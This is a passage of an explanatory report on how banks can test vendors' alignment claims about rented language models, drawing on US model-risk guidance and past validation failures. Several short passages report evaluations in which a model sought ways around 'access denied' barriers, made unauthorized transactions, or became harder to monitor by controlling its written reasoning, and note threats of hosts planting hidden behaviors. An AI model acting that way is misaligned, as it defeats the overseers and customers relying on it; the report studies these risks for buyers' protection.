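# How organizations that buy AI models can independently check vendors' alignment claims

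## What the buyer is told and what the buyer can see

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, usually one that works with language, which customers adapt to their own tasks. Few organizations build their own. Manoles (2026) points out in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges* that most traditional financial institutions rely on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These vendors also make alignment claims, which are statements about what training has made a model do or not do, such as follow its instructions or refuse to help with crimes. The buyer normally reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the buyer's software send text to the model and receive text back, but doesn't let the buyer inspect the model's internal workings.

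Suppose a bank wants software that answers customers' questions about missed mortgage payments. Under the bank's written policy for these conversations, staff may explain a borrower's options, but they may not promise a payment plan that nobody has approved, and they must pass a customer in distress to a trained colleague. A vendor offers the bank a model through an API and says that it "stays within the bank's written policy" in 99.5% of conversations. If that figure is accurate, one conversation in 200 breaks the policy, so a bank with 10,000 such conversations a month should expect about 50 violations. The percentage would be the same whether the model was a little curt in those 50 conversations or told 50 borrowers that they could skip a payment.

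### How training shapes conduct

Ordinary banking software follows rules that a programmer wrote. If one rule blocks transfers above a limit, the software blocks every such transfer, and an auditor can find the rule in the code.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that the developer sets by training. In the first stage the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each step a program compares the model's prediction with the word that really came next and computes the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then shifts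 every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight, and η sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the model continues text fluently, but it follows the manner of the text so far, whether polite or rude, true or false.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an already trained model behaves. The developer can adjust the model's weights using examples of the conduct it wants. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another model score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September 2026, describes a large and varied set of training examples that show how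 OpenAI's principles apply in real situations.

The bank's policy typically reaches the model as text at the start of each conversation. Training has made answers that respect such text more probable, but no one in this process writes the policy as a condition that every answer must meet. Because of the random draw, the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, and a change of wording can also shift the odds.

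OpenAI has measured how far this tendency falls short of a rule. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test six of the company's models against its *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how they should behave. In one conversation, a business has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three; the compliant answer is one haiku. The bank faces the same problem when a borrower pleads with the model to depart from the arrears policy. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded all the answers, including its own. Compliance ran from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87%. These results show that OpenAI's models sometimes miss its own standard on everyday requests, even when no one is trying to trick them. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores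 too seriously, since the mix of prompts does not reflect how people use the models, so the 87% does not mean that 13% of real conversations go wrong.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the latest version of the document, and it can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those in training. The last two reasons matter most to the bank. A model that handles a thousand ordinary arrears questions well may still mishandle a question from a daughter about her dead father's mortgage.

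Rates also vary widely with the test, even for the same model in the same month. When automated attackers posed as users and tried to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time, according to OpenAI. In a different test on the same card, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during an office task and looked for a way around it in 19% of runs.

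### From the developer to the buyer

The vendor in the mortgage example fine-tuned a developer's foundation model on sample conversations about arrears, using the developer's online service. It runs the resulting model on a cloud host's servers and sells it to banks. Each party in this chain can change what a borrower reads.

| Party | Part in the mortgage example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
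| Developer | Trains the foundation model and runs the fine-tuning service | The weights, the safety filters, how long a version stays on sale |
| Cloud host | Runs the model on its machines | The serving software, its own filters and, in principle, which model answers |
| Vendor | Adapts the model and sells it to the bank | The fine-tuning examples, the standing instructions, the choice of developer and version |
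| Bank | Writes the policy and puts the model on its website | The policy text, the tools and customer records that the model can use |

The configuration consists of the model version, filters, tools, settings and system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A buyer can learn little of this from a product's name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards flag a question to Fable, a different and less capable model often answers it, according to Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

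Anthropic announced that switch, but it planned to make at least one other restriction invisible. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted a passage from the June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 stating that limits on the model's help with building advanced language models "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later revised the passage. Mortgage questions are far from that subject, but the episode shows that a developer can weaken a model's answers on a chosen topic without any signal to the customer.

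A more ordinary risk for the bank is that a vendor fixes a problem in its own application but not in the model it sells. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat application, while it worked on a training fix for later models. A firm that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get that change, and some of a bank's borrowers in arrears are likely to be having thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Prompts can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In adversarial tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on office software, OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% once the instructions included a policy on when to ask for approval.

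The cloud host is harder to assess. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 on its own platform, through marketplaces, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For the model's fast mode, Google's cloud has one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. GPT-6 Astra is also available from both OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that customers of hosted models cannot independently confirm that the provider did the agreed fine-tuning or that the agreed model produced a given answer. A dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model or plant a hidden behavior. Jin and colleagues describe these as threats to design against, and most hosts have a reputation to lose. They also note that an honest provider has no way to prove that it did what it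 agreed to do.

Models can also change for innocent reasons. Manoles warns that a developer may update a model without notice, so that a system that worked last month behaves differently today. Access can also stop. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, and Anthropic's *Newsroom* announced a global return on July 1. A vendor whose product depended on Fable 5 would have had to replace it within hours, and any test results its customers held would have described the old model.

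### Where the claims appear

Vendors make their boldest alignment claims in sales material. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The news outlet Transformer quoted the line in English, and it appears in Filipino in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A buyer can't test this claim because it doesn't specify any behavior or how often it occurs. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 is more guarded, saying that the company tests its models to ensure that they "meet Anthropic's standards for safety, security, and reliability". Anthropic sets those standards itself, and the page refers readers to the system card for the results.

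A system card is a developer's report of what it found when it tested a model. The card for Fable 5 is 319 pages long. System cards are much more candid than sales pages. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because it can better control the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most alignment measures but was slightly easier to lead astray with a harmful system prompt. A buyer who upgraded because of the overall result could miss the one measure that mattered to it. Developers also revise system cards after publication. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a warning that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. Because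 of such changes, a buyer who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

Some developers also publish risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other claims, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The company publishes the report with redactions, and it focuses on catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors such as a wrong answer about a missed payment.

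Behavior specifications describe what a developer is aiming for. OpenAI explains that its Model Spec "is not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and the document usually describes behavior OpenAI is targeting up to three months ahead. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's above those of the business that builds on the model, and the business's above those of the user. That ranking is the closest the document comes to a promise about the bank's policy. The Model Spec covers only the model, not the filters and monitoring around it. A specification also may not cover every model a vendor offers. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, public in draft since September 14, 2026, sets boundaries for the models that Microsoft develops in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). A customer who rents another developer's model from Microsoft's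 cloud cannot rely on it.

A contract could bind the vendor to a claim, but contract documents on conduct may bind the customer instead. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, for instance, lists requirements that all customers of its AI services must meet. A host does not necessarily add evidence of its own. Microsoft (2023) committed to referring buyers of OpenAI's models on its cloud to the results OpenAI makes available from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A bank that gets the same assurance from the developer, host and vendor may therefore have only one piece of evidence.

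### What the buyer can see

The bank has black-box access, which means it can send inputs to the model and read outputs but can't see the weights or the activity inside. White-box access means being able to inspect or alter the weights and internal activity. In the mortgage example, only the developer, and perhaps the host, has it. The vendor may have no more access than the bank, because customers of services such as OpenAI's submit their fine-tuning data and then, as Jin and colleagues describe, reach the tuned model only through the API. Whoever computed the 99.5% probably did it by asking the model questions and reading its answers, which the bank can also do.

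Developers also withhold much other information. Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters (weights), the architecture, or the training data and methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*.

Banks call the remaining work validation, which is an assessment by people other than the developer of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The bank rules that require validation also call for effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get a model changed or refused. A buyer of an outside foundation model loses the chance to trace an answer back to the assumptions that produced it. Manoles thinks such models make traditional validation and monitoring "nearly impossible", which is fair as a description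 of that loss but too strong if it means a buyer can learn nothing. He mentions institutions that test these models through extensive analysis of inputs and outputs.

Buyers need independent checks because the vendor knows the model better than any customer and earns money if the customer believes the claim. In the mortgage example, the vendor chose the test conversations, decided what counted as staying within the policy, and picked which result to print. The figure could still be accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish unflattering results about their own products, and a vendor that misleads a bank may lose it as a customer. But the bank cannot tell from the sales document alone whether the 99.5% came from a careful test or was the best of six attempts.

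Even an honest vendor could not settle the matter, because it has not read the bank's complaint files, does not know how the bank's borrowers write when they are frightened about losing a house, and may have run its test on another lender's policy. The bank has all of that material, and it can send the API as many questions as its budget and the vendor's terms allow.

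## What bank rules ask of a model the bank did not build

Banks relied on other firms' models long before language models existed. They buy credit scores, fraud detectors and pricing software, often without seeing the formula, and US supervisors have told them how to check such products since 2011. The current guidance does not cover the kind of model that would answer the bank's borrowers who are behind on their payments. It is still useful to a buyer because it divides checking another firm's model into parts, and the buyer can consider whether each part requires access to the weights.

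### The 2011 guidance

On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), traces the guidance to banks' growing use of models, which new capital rules had encouraged.

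The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A formula for predicting mortgage defaults is a typical example:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × LTV + b₂ × M

Here p is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, LTV is the loan as a share of the house's value, and M is the number of payments the borrower has missed. The developer estimates a, b₁ and b₂ from records of past loans.

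Validating such a formula has three parts. One is conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and the data make sense. The validators would expect b₁ to be positive, because a borrower who owes nearly the full value of the house loses little by defaulting. They would want an explanation if it were negative. They would also ask whether the developer's loan records covered a recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what happened. If the formula gives each of 5,000 loans a 2% chance of default, it predicts about 100 defaults. Suppose 160 borrowers default. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so 160 would be about six standard deviations above the prediction. Real defaults cluster, because one factory closure can hit hundreds of borrowers at once, so the validators would look for such an event before concluding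 that the formula is wrong. Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks while the bank uses the model, because the bank's products and customers change.

The 2011 guidance also introduced effective challenge, which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence in the bank that someone acts on their findings. The agencies suggested strengthening incentives by tying validators' pay to "the quality of model validations and the degree of critical, unbiased review". They also told banks to review every model at least once a year.

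All of this applied to bought models too, with some additions. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, banks had to obtain developmental evidence from the vendor (the record of how it designed, built and tested the product), validate the model independently, and keep a contingency plan in case the vendor's service failed. The demand for developmental evidence created conflict, because vendors had good reason to keep their formulas secret, while banks' validators had to approve formulas they had never seen. The agencies never settled how much a vendor must disclose, and in 2026 they acknowledged that a bank may not get the code, data or methodology it would have for a model of its own.

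### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modeling. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), drops much of the detail but keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, which now requires expertise, independence and organizational standing.

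| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or the OCC; $1 billion in assets from the FDIC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| How often to validate | At least once a year | No set interval |
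| Vendor models | Obtain developmental evidence, validate independently, plan for losing the vendor | Develop an understanding of the model, monitor it, analyze outcomes |
| Ignoring the guidance | Unclear; the text refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

The arrears assistant would fit badly under either definition because, although it computes probabilities internally, it gives the borrower a written reply, which is hard to call a quantitative estimate. Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces new text or other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out actions in several steps, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the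 guidance leaves out.

SR 26-2 can cover one part of a product and not another. The consultancy CRA notes in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that agentic systems often contain traditional models. If the assistant used the default formula before deciding which options to show a borrower, SR 26-2 would cover the formula but not the assistant.

A footnote to the promise of no supervisory criticism also lets supervisors act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If an examiner learned that the assistant was telling borrowers to skip payments, the examiner would have to cite a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, not just a departure from SR 26-2. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns banks against reading this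 as freedom. It argues that SR 26-2 has the same design as SR 11-7, which the agencies issued as guidance but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed as a rule. That comparison goes too far, because SR 11-7 contained no disclaimer like the one in SR 26-2. The article's prediction that examiners would keep asking banks how they test generative AI and who challenges it has held up better.

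Other changes make examiners less likely to look at a product like the arrears assistant. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7, according to CRA, also included poor strategic decisions and damage to reputation. Fifty bad promises a month could seriously harm 50 families but barely affect the accounts of a bank with $30 billion in assets. CRA argues that legal failures tend to become financial ones and that banks should weigh both. Even so, a bank that validates only what its examiners insist on would have little reason to look closely at the assistant.

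Practitioners disagree about whether the new section on vendors is stricter or more lenient for banks. CRA thinks it is stricter, because banks must now understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance even when the code is proprietary. Sullivan & Cromwell call it "a lighter touch". The wording supports Sullivan & Cromwell, because the list that CRA relies on describes "sound practice" in a document that disclaims any enforceable standard. CRA also sells help with this work, which gives it an interest in the stricter reading. CRA is still right that the list is long for a small bank with no leverage over a large vendor, and it suggests that such banks work together and share validation standards.

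The agencies also dropped the explicit call for contingency plans. Sullivan & Cromwell advised banks that depend heavily on outside models to consider this change carefully. Eight weeks later, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the export-control directive. SR 26-2 would not have covered a product built on Fable 5, but the old advice to have a contingency plan would have helped the product's buyers.

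### What examiners may ask now

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also promised a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, said the request would come "in the near future". In July, CRA still described the request as planned. Examiners have had no federal model-risk guidance on generative AI in the meantime, and two groups of supervisors have written material for them.

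The OCC published a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4, 2026. The term follows an executive order and covers everything the agency used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. Most of the framework's advice is qualified with "may" or "could". The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no expectations for banks and no enforceable standards, though it does show what an examiner may have in mind.

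Its main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This makes the assistant's permissions a central question for the bank. An assistant that explains a borrower's options needs fewer controls than one that can also move a payment date, even if the same model runs both.

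The framework has sixteen components, and it groups testing, vendor risk and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls keep working. Uses with graver consequences may warrant more rigorous testing and more independent validation. For outside models, the OCC advises that the principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work where it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. That could justify less testing, because the bank cannot see inside the model, or more, because the model keeps changing, but a bank with something to lose should test more.

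Two other suggestions fit the arrears assistant closely. The first is that a bank write down, before deployment and after any material change, what the system should and should not do, what data it can reach, and when a person must step in. The second is that it monitor both average performance, which is all the vendor's 99.5% covers, and rare events that could cause serious harm.

State supervisors had moved first. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI Supervisory Framework for state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms on September 16, 2026, according to Targeted News Service's *CSBS Announces AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The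 framework also covers the generative systems that the federal guidance omits, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

A bank cannot avoid these questions by saying it uses no AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) explains that examiners could still ask for its list of vendors and its records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. The vendor list can also help the bank consider risk in aggregate, as SR 26-2 asks, including risk from models that depend on the same data or methods. For example, a bank might buy its arrears assistant, complaint sorter and fraud alerts from three vendors that all rent the same foundation model. A bad update to that model would affect all three products, but a list of product names alone would not show that they share it.

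In September 2026 the agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 general guidance on suppliers with a shorter, less prescriptive version, and took comments until November 16. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities. If the assistant makes an unauthorized promise to a borrower, the borrower's dispute will be with the bank.

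### Other countries

SR 11-7 prompted similar guidance around the world, but the later versions have diverged. According to CRA, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority recast SR 11-7's ideas as five principles in SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, and the UK and Canada are both explicitly adding AI to their model-risk guidance. Canada's Guideline E-23 has the broadest definition of a model, covering essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output, including black-box AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead has guidance specific to AI, built on inventories, assessments of materiality, fairness and explainability.

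The same arrears assistant would therefore count as a model in Toronto but fall outside the model-risk guidance in New York. For banks that work in several countries, CRA recommends keeping a single inventory of every AI use, mapping it to whichever rules apply, and treating the strictest overlapping requirement as binding. A bank that operates only in the US could reasonably adopt the Canadian definition voluntarily, since the assistant would then belong in its model inventory whether or not a paragraph of English counts as an estimate.

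The European Union handles model risk mainly through binding rules on the models banks use to calculate their capital. Its AI Act separately classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. The resulting duties start on December 2, 2027, under a deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026. An assistant that only explains options to existing borrowers may not count as high-risk, but it might if it also judged who could afford a payment plan.

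### Whether anyone can validate a foundation model

One bank's head of AI told Risk.net, a trade publication, that a foundation model cannot be validated. There is a good case for this. SR 26-2 says that sound development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and validation asks whether the model performs as expected for that purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose: the same model can write poetry, fix software and explain mortgage arrears, and no bank could define expected performance across all those uses. The bank also cannot examine the training data, and the model may give different answers to the same question. The American Banker article agrees at least that SR 11-7 was a poor fit, and argues that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

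Others reply that a bank has to validate only its own use of the foundation model, not the model itself. SR 11-7 already called for banks to validate their use of vendor products. SR 26-2 adds that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and that a sound model becomes risky when people misapply it. The arrears assistant does have a purpose, and the bank can check its conduct against a written policy, the needs of a known group of customers and a short list of things it must never do. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must face these risks whether or not regulators issue definitive guidance.

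The two kinds of model differ most in what the bank can conclude from a test. If validators know that b₁, the coefficient on LTV, is positive, they can conclude that a higher LTV raises the predicted risk for every loan, including untested loans, provided that nothing else about the loan changes. Validators have no such coefficient to check in a language model, so good results in 5,000 test conversations support conclusions about similar conversations but much weaker conclusions about unusual ones.

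So the head of AI is right about the foundation model as a general product, but the bank can still check the assistant, as long as it limits its finding to one configuration, one kind of conversation and one period of time. CRA sensibly advises banks to gather evidence and explain how each of the old principles carries over, rather than merely assert that they still apply, which it thinks would help nobody.

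### Conceptual soundness without the weights

This part of validation is the most limited when a vendor built the model. SR 26-2 describes it as assessing and documenting the model's design, construction and testing during development, and the bank has no first-hand access to any of these for the foundation model. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures, which are meant to show what drives a model's output, or benchmarking against other models. Most interpretability work on a language model requires the weights, so a bank without them is left with benchmarking.

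For an ordinary vendor model, CRA expects a large bank to work out roughly what the vendor did and build a rival model as a benchmark. No bank will build a rival to GPT-6 Astra, but any bank can pay to use another developer's model. The bank could give the same 500 borrowers' messages to the assistant, the other model and its own trained staff, then read the cases where the answers differ. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that they are right, because they probably learned from much of the same text and may share a mistake. The staff are the better benchmark because they know the policy.

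The bank can also test how the answers respond to changes in the input. Changing only a borrower's surname should not alter the options on offer, while adding that she has lost her job should. It can then remove the arrears policy from the system prompt and run the same messages again. If C₁ is the share of replies that comply with the policy when the assistant has been given it, and C₀ the share when it has not, then

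effect of the policy text = C₁ − C₀

Suppose C₁ is 99% and C₀ is 97%. The policy text is responsible for only two percentage points, and the rest comes from habits the model already had. The vendor could truthfully report 99% compliance, but the bank would have little reason to expect the assistant to follow next year's policy if it conflicted with those habits. A better test would include a rule that a polite, helpful model is inclined to break, such as never offering to waive a late fee. The bank can run these tests without the model's weights, but it needs control of the system prompt, which the vendor may have to provide.

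Part of the design is open to inspection because the bank wrote the policy and chose which customer records the assistant can read. SR 26-2 asks banks to document, justify and evaluate any customization of a vendor's model. The justification should start with why the job needs a language model at all. If the bank offers borrowers in arrears only six options, a form with six fixed answers might serve most of them, and an auditor could read the whole form.

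The developer's system card also counts as developmental evidence. Validators should judge how thorough it is and whether it is relevant to the bank's use. In the mortgage example, the vendor later fine-tuned the model, so the card doesn't describe the version the bank's customers will talk to.

### Outcomes and monitoring

Outcomes analysis carries over best to a model the bank did not build, because it never required seeing inside the model. But it works differently for the assistant than for a default formula. The bank can check a formula's prediction a year later by seeing whether the borrower defaulted. The assistant's replies aren't predictions, so no later event proves them right or wrong. Someone has to compare a reply with the policy, and two careful reviewers may disagree about whether "we can usually work something out" is a promise.

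Some consequences do come to light, as when a borrower produces a transcript in which the assistant offered her a payment holiday, or a complaint shows that it never passed a desperate customer to a member of staff. But this evidence is late and skewed, because a borrower who is happy with an unauthorized promise has no reason to complain until the bank asks for its money. The bank therefore has to read a sample of ordinary conversations instead of waiting for problems to surface.

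Before launch, the bank has no outcomes to check. SR 26-2 says validation should generally come before first use, and where an urgent business need prevents that, it recommends limits on use and closer monitoring. The same precautions suit a model that the bank can only partly validate. The bank could first test the assistant on old conversations that its staff handled, where the right answer is known, and then have the assistant draft replies for staff to approve, an arrangement the OCC's framework calls human-in-the-loop. Some uses of a foundation model are much easier to check. If a model reads borrowers' income from scanned payslips, the bank can compare the model's figures with the payslips, much as it would for any older software.

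Monitoring a rented model is harder in a way the agencies did not have to consider in 2011. The default formula stays the same until someone at the bank changes it, so when its predictions get worse, the bank usually suspects a change in the borrowers or the economy. With a rented model, the developer, the vendor or the host may also have changed something. To tell these causes apart, the bank can keep a fixed set of test conversations and rerun it on a schedule. If compliance on the fixed set falls by more than chance would explain, something in the configuration has probably changed. If it holds steady while live conversations get worse, the borrowers are probably asking new things.

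SR 26-2 sets no review interval and ties the timing of validation partly to how often the model changes. For frequently updated AI models, this is a better rule than the old minimum of one review a year. Anthropic released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 in 2026, so a bank that reviewed only once that year could have missed a whole version.

Effective challenge also works differently when nobody at the bank can retrain the model. SR 26-2 calls for challengers with the standing "to effect any change". Validators who find a fault in the bank's own default formula can send it back to the colleagues who wrote it. If they find that the assistant gives way whenever a borrower pleads, they can have the prompt rewritten, route those conversations to staff, or keep the product off the website, but they can't order the developer to fix the weights. The power to reject a model therefore matters more than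 it does for one built in-house, and validators are most likely to have it if they start work before the bank signs the contract and announces a launch date.

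## How validation and supervision failed in three documented cases

Assigning someone to check a model does not ensure that anyone will fix its faults. Three failures in American finance are unusually well documented: a trading loss at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In each case, people responsible for checking a model could read its formulas, which the buyer of a foundation model cannot do.

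### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In the first three months of 2012, its traders in London roughly tripled the portfolio's net size, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

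The bank limited such trading partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% VaR, meaning that losses should exceed the figure on about one trading day in 20. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σ, then

95% VaR = 1.645 × σ

so any mistake that halves σ also halves the reported risk.

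In January 2012 the CIO's growing positions pushed JPMorgan Chase over its bank-wide VaR limit of $125 million, and senior management temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of the bank's slides from that July, shows that management expected VaR to fall soon because the CIO would have a new model. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model at the end of January, and the CIO's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million without the CIO selling anything.

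A management task force at the bank published its own report in January 2013, and it contains the most detailed account of the model. The mathematician who built it had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to one of the traders whose risk it would measure. He had asked for more help and did not get enough. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy figures by hand from one to the next. At one step the spreadsheet was meant to express the change in an estimated default rate as a share of the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead:

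intended change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

calculated change = (new − old) / (new + old)

The spreadsheet always calculated exactly half the intended change. If the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8%. The task force thought this had probably halved the volatility going into the model. The new method was supposed to give lower figures even without the mistake, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

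The Model Review Group was in the best position to stop this. It knew about the manual spreadsheets and called the process "error prone", but it approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the work later, which the CIO never did. It also accepted limited backtesting, which is outcomes analysis on past data. The task force found that the trader, the CIO's risk staff and the mathematician had all pressed the group to hurry, and it found some evidence that the group hurried as a result.

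The CIO's own risk managers had another chance to catch the problem in late February, when a different measure put possible losses over a full year at $6.3 billion. The CIO's senior market-risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The CIO broke its risk limits more than 330 times across all its main measures in the first four months of the year. According to a summary of the task force's findings in the trade publication CFO, the risk managers were not independent enough to challenge the traders, and the risk chief was still learning the job.

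The OCC, the bank's supervisor, had about 65 examiners on site. In 2010 it warned the CIO to document its investment decisions better, but the CIO's head strongly resisted and the OCC did not follow up. The subcommittee found that JPMorgan left the derivatives portfolio out of its routine reports and did not tell the OCC how fast it was growing. But the bank's regular risk notices showed the breach of the VaR limit and mentioned the new model. The subcommittee faulted the OCC for not questioning a model that cut reported risk so sharply. The examiners also did not notice when some of the CIO's monthly reports stopped arriving.

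The task force was a group of the bank's own executives, so its views on blame need some caution. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that its opinion of Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, matched Dimon's own earlier opinion of himself. The task force did conclude that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". The same criticism would be fair of anyone who buys a product on the strength of a sales document. The task force's account of the spreadsheets is more credible than its account of Dimon, because the bank gained nothing by admitting to them.

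The review mainly lacked independence. The Model Review Group had enough expertise to see the danger in the spreadsheets, but the people pressing it for a quick answer stood to gain from the approval. A lack of standing may also be to blame, since the CIO ignored hundreds of other breaches and might have ignored an accurate VaR too. But a breach of the bank-wide VaR limit had reached Dimon himself, who agreed to the temporary increase in the limit, and the new model hid that breach.

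### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Model Review Group spent too little time on a new model, while the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept an old one for too long.

The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to design a stress test to calculate how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO's test took effect in 2002. Its equations were much like the default formula in the previous section, but they also included the path of house prices.

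In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the standard American home loan. They found that OFHEO never changed the equations or their parameters while the rule was in force. Meanwhile, lenders were making more loans to people who put little money down or did not prove their income.

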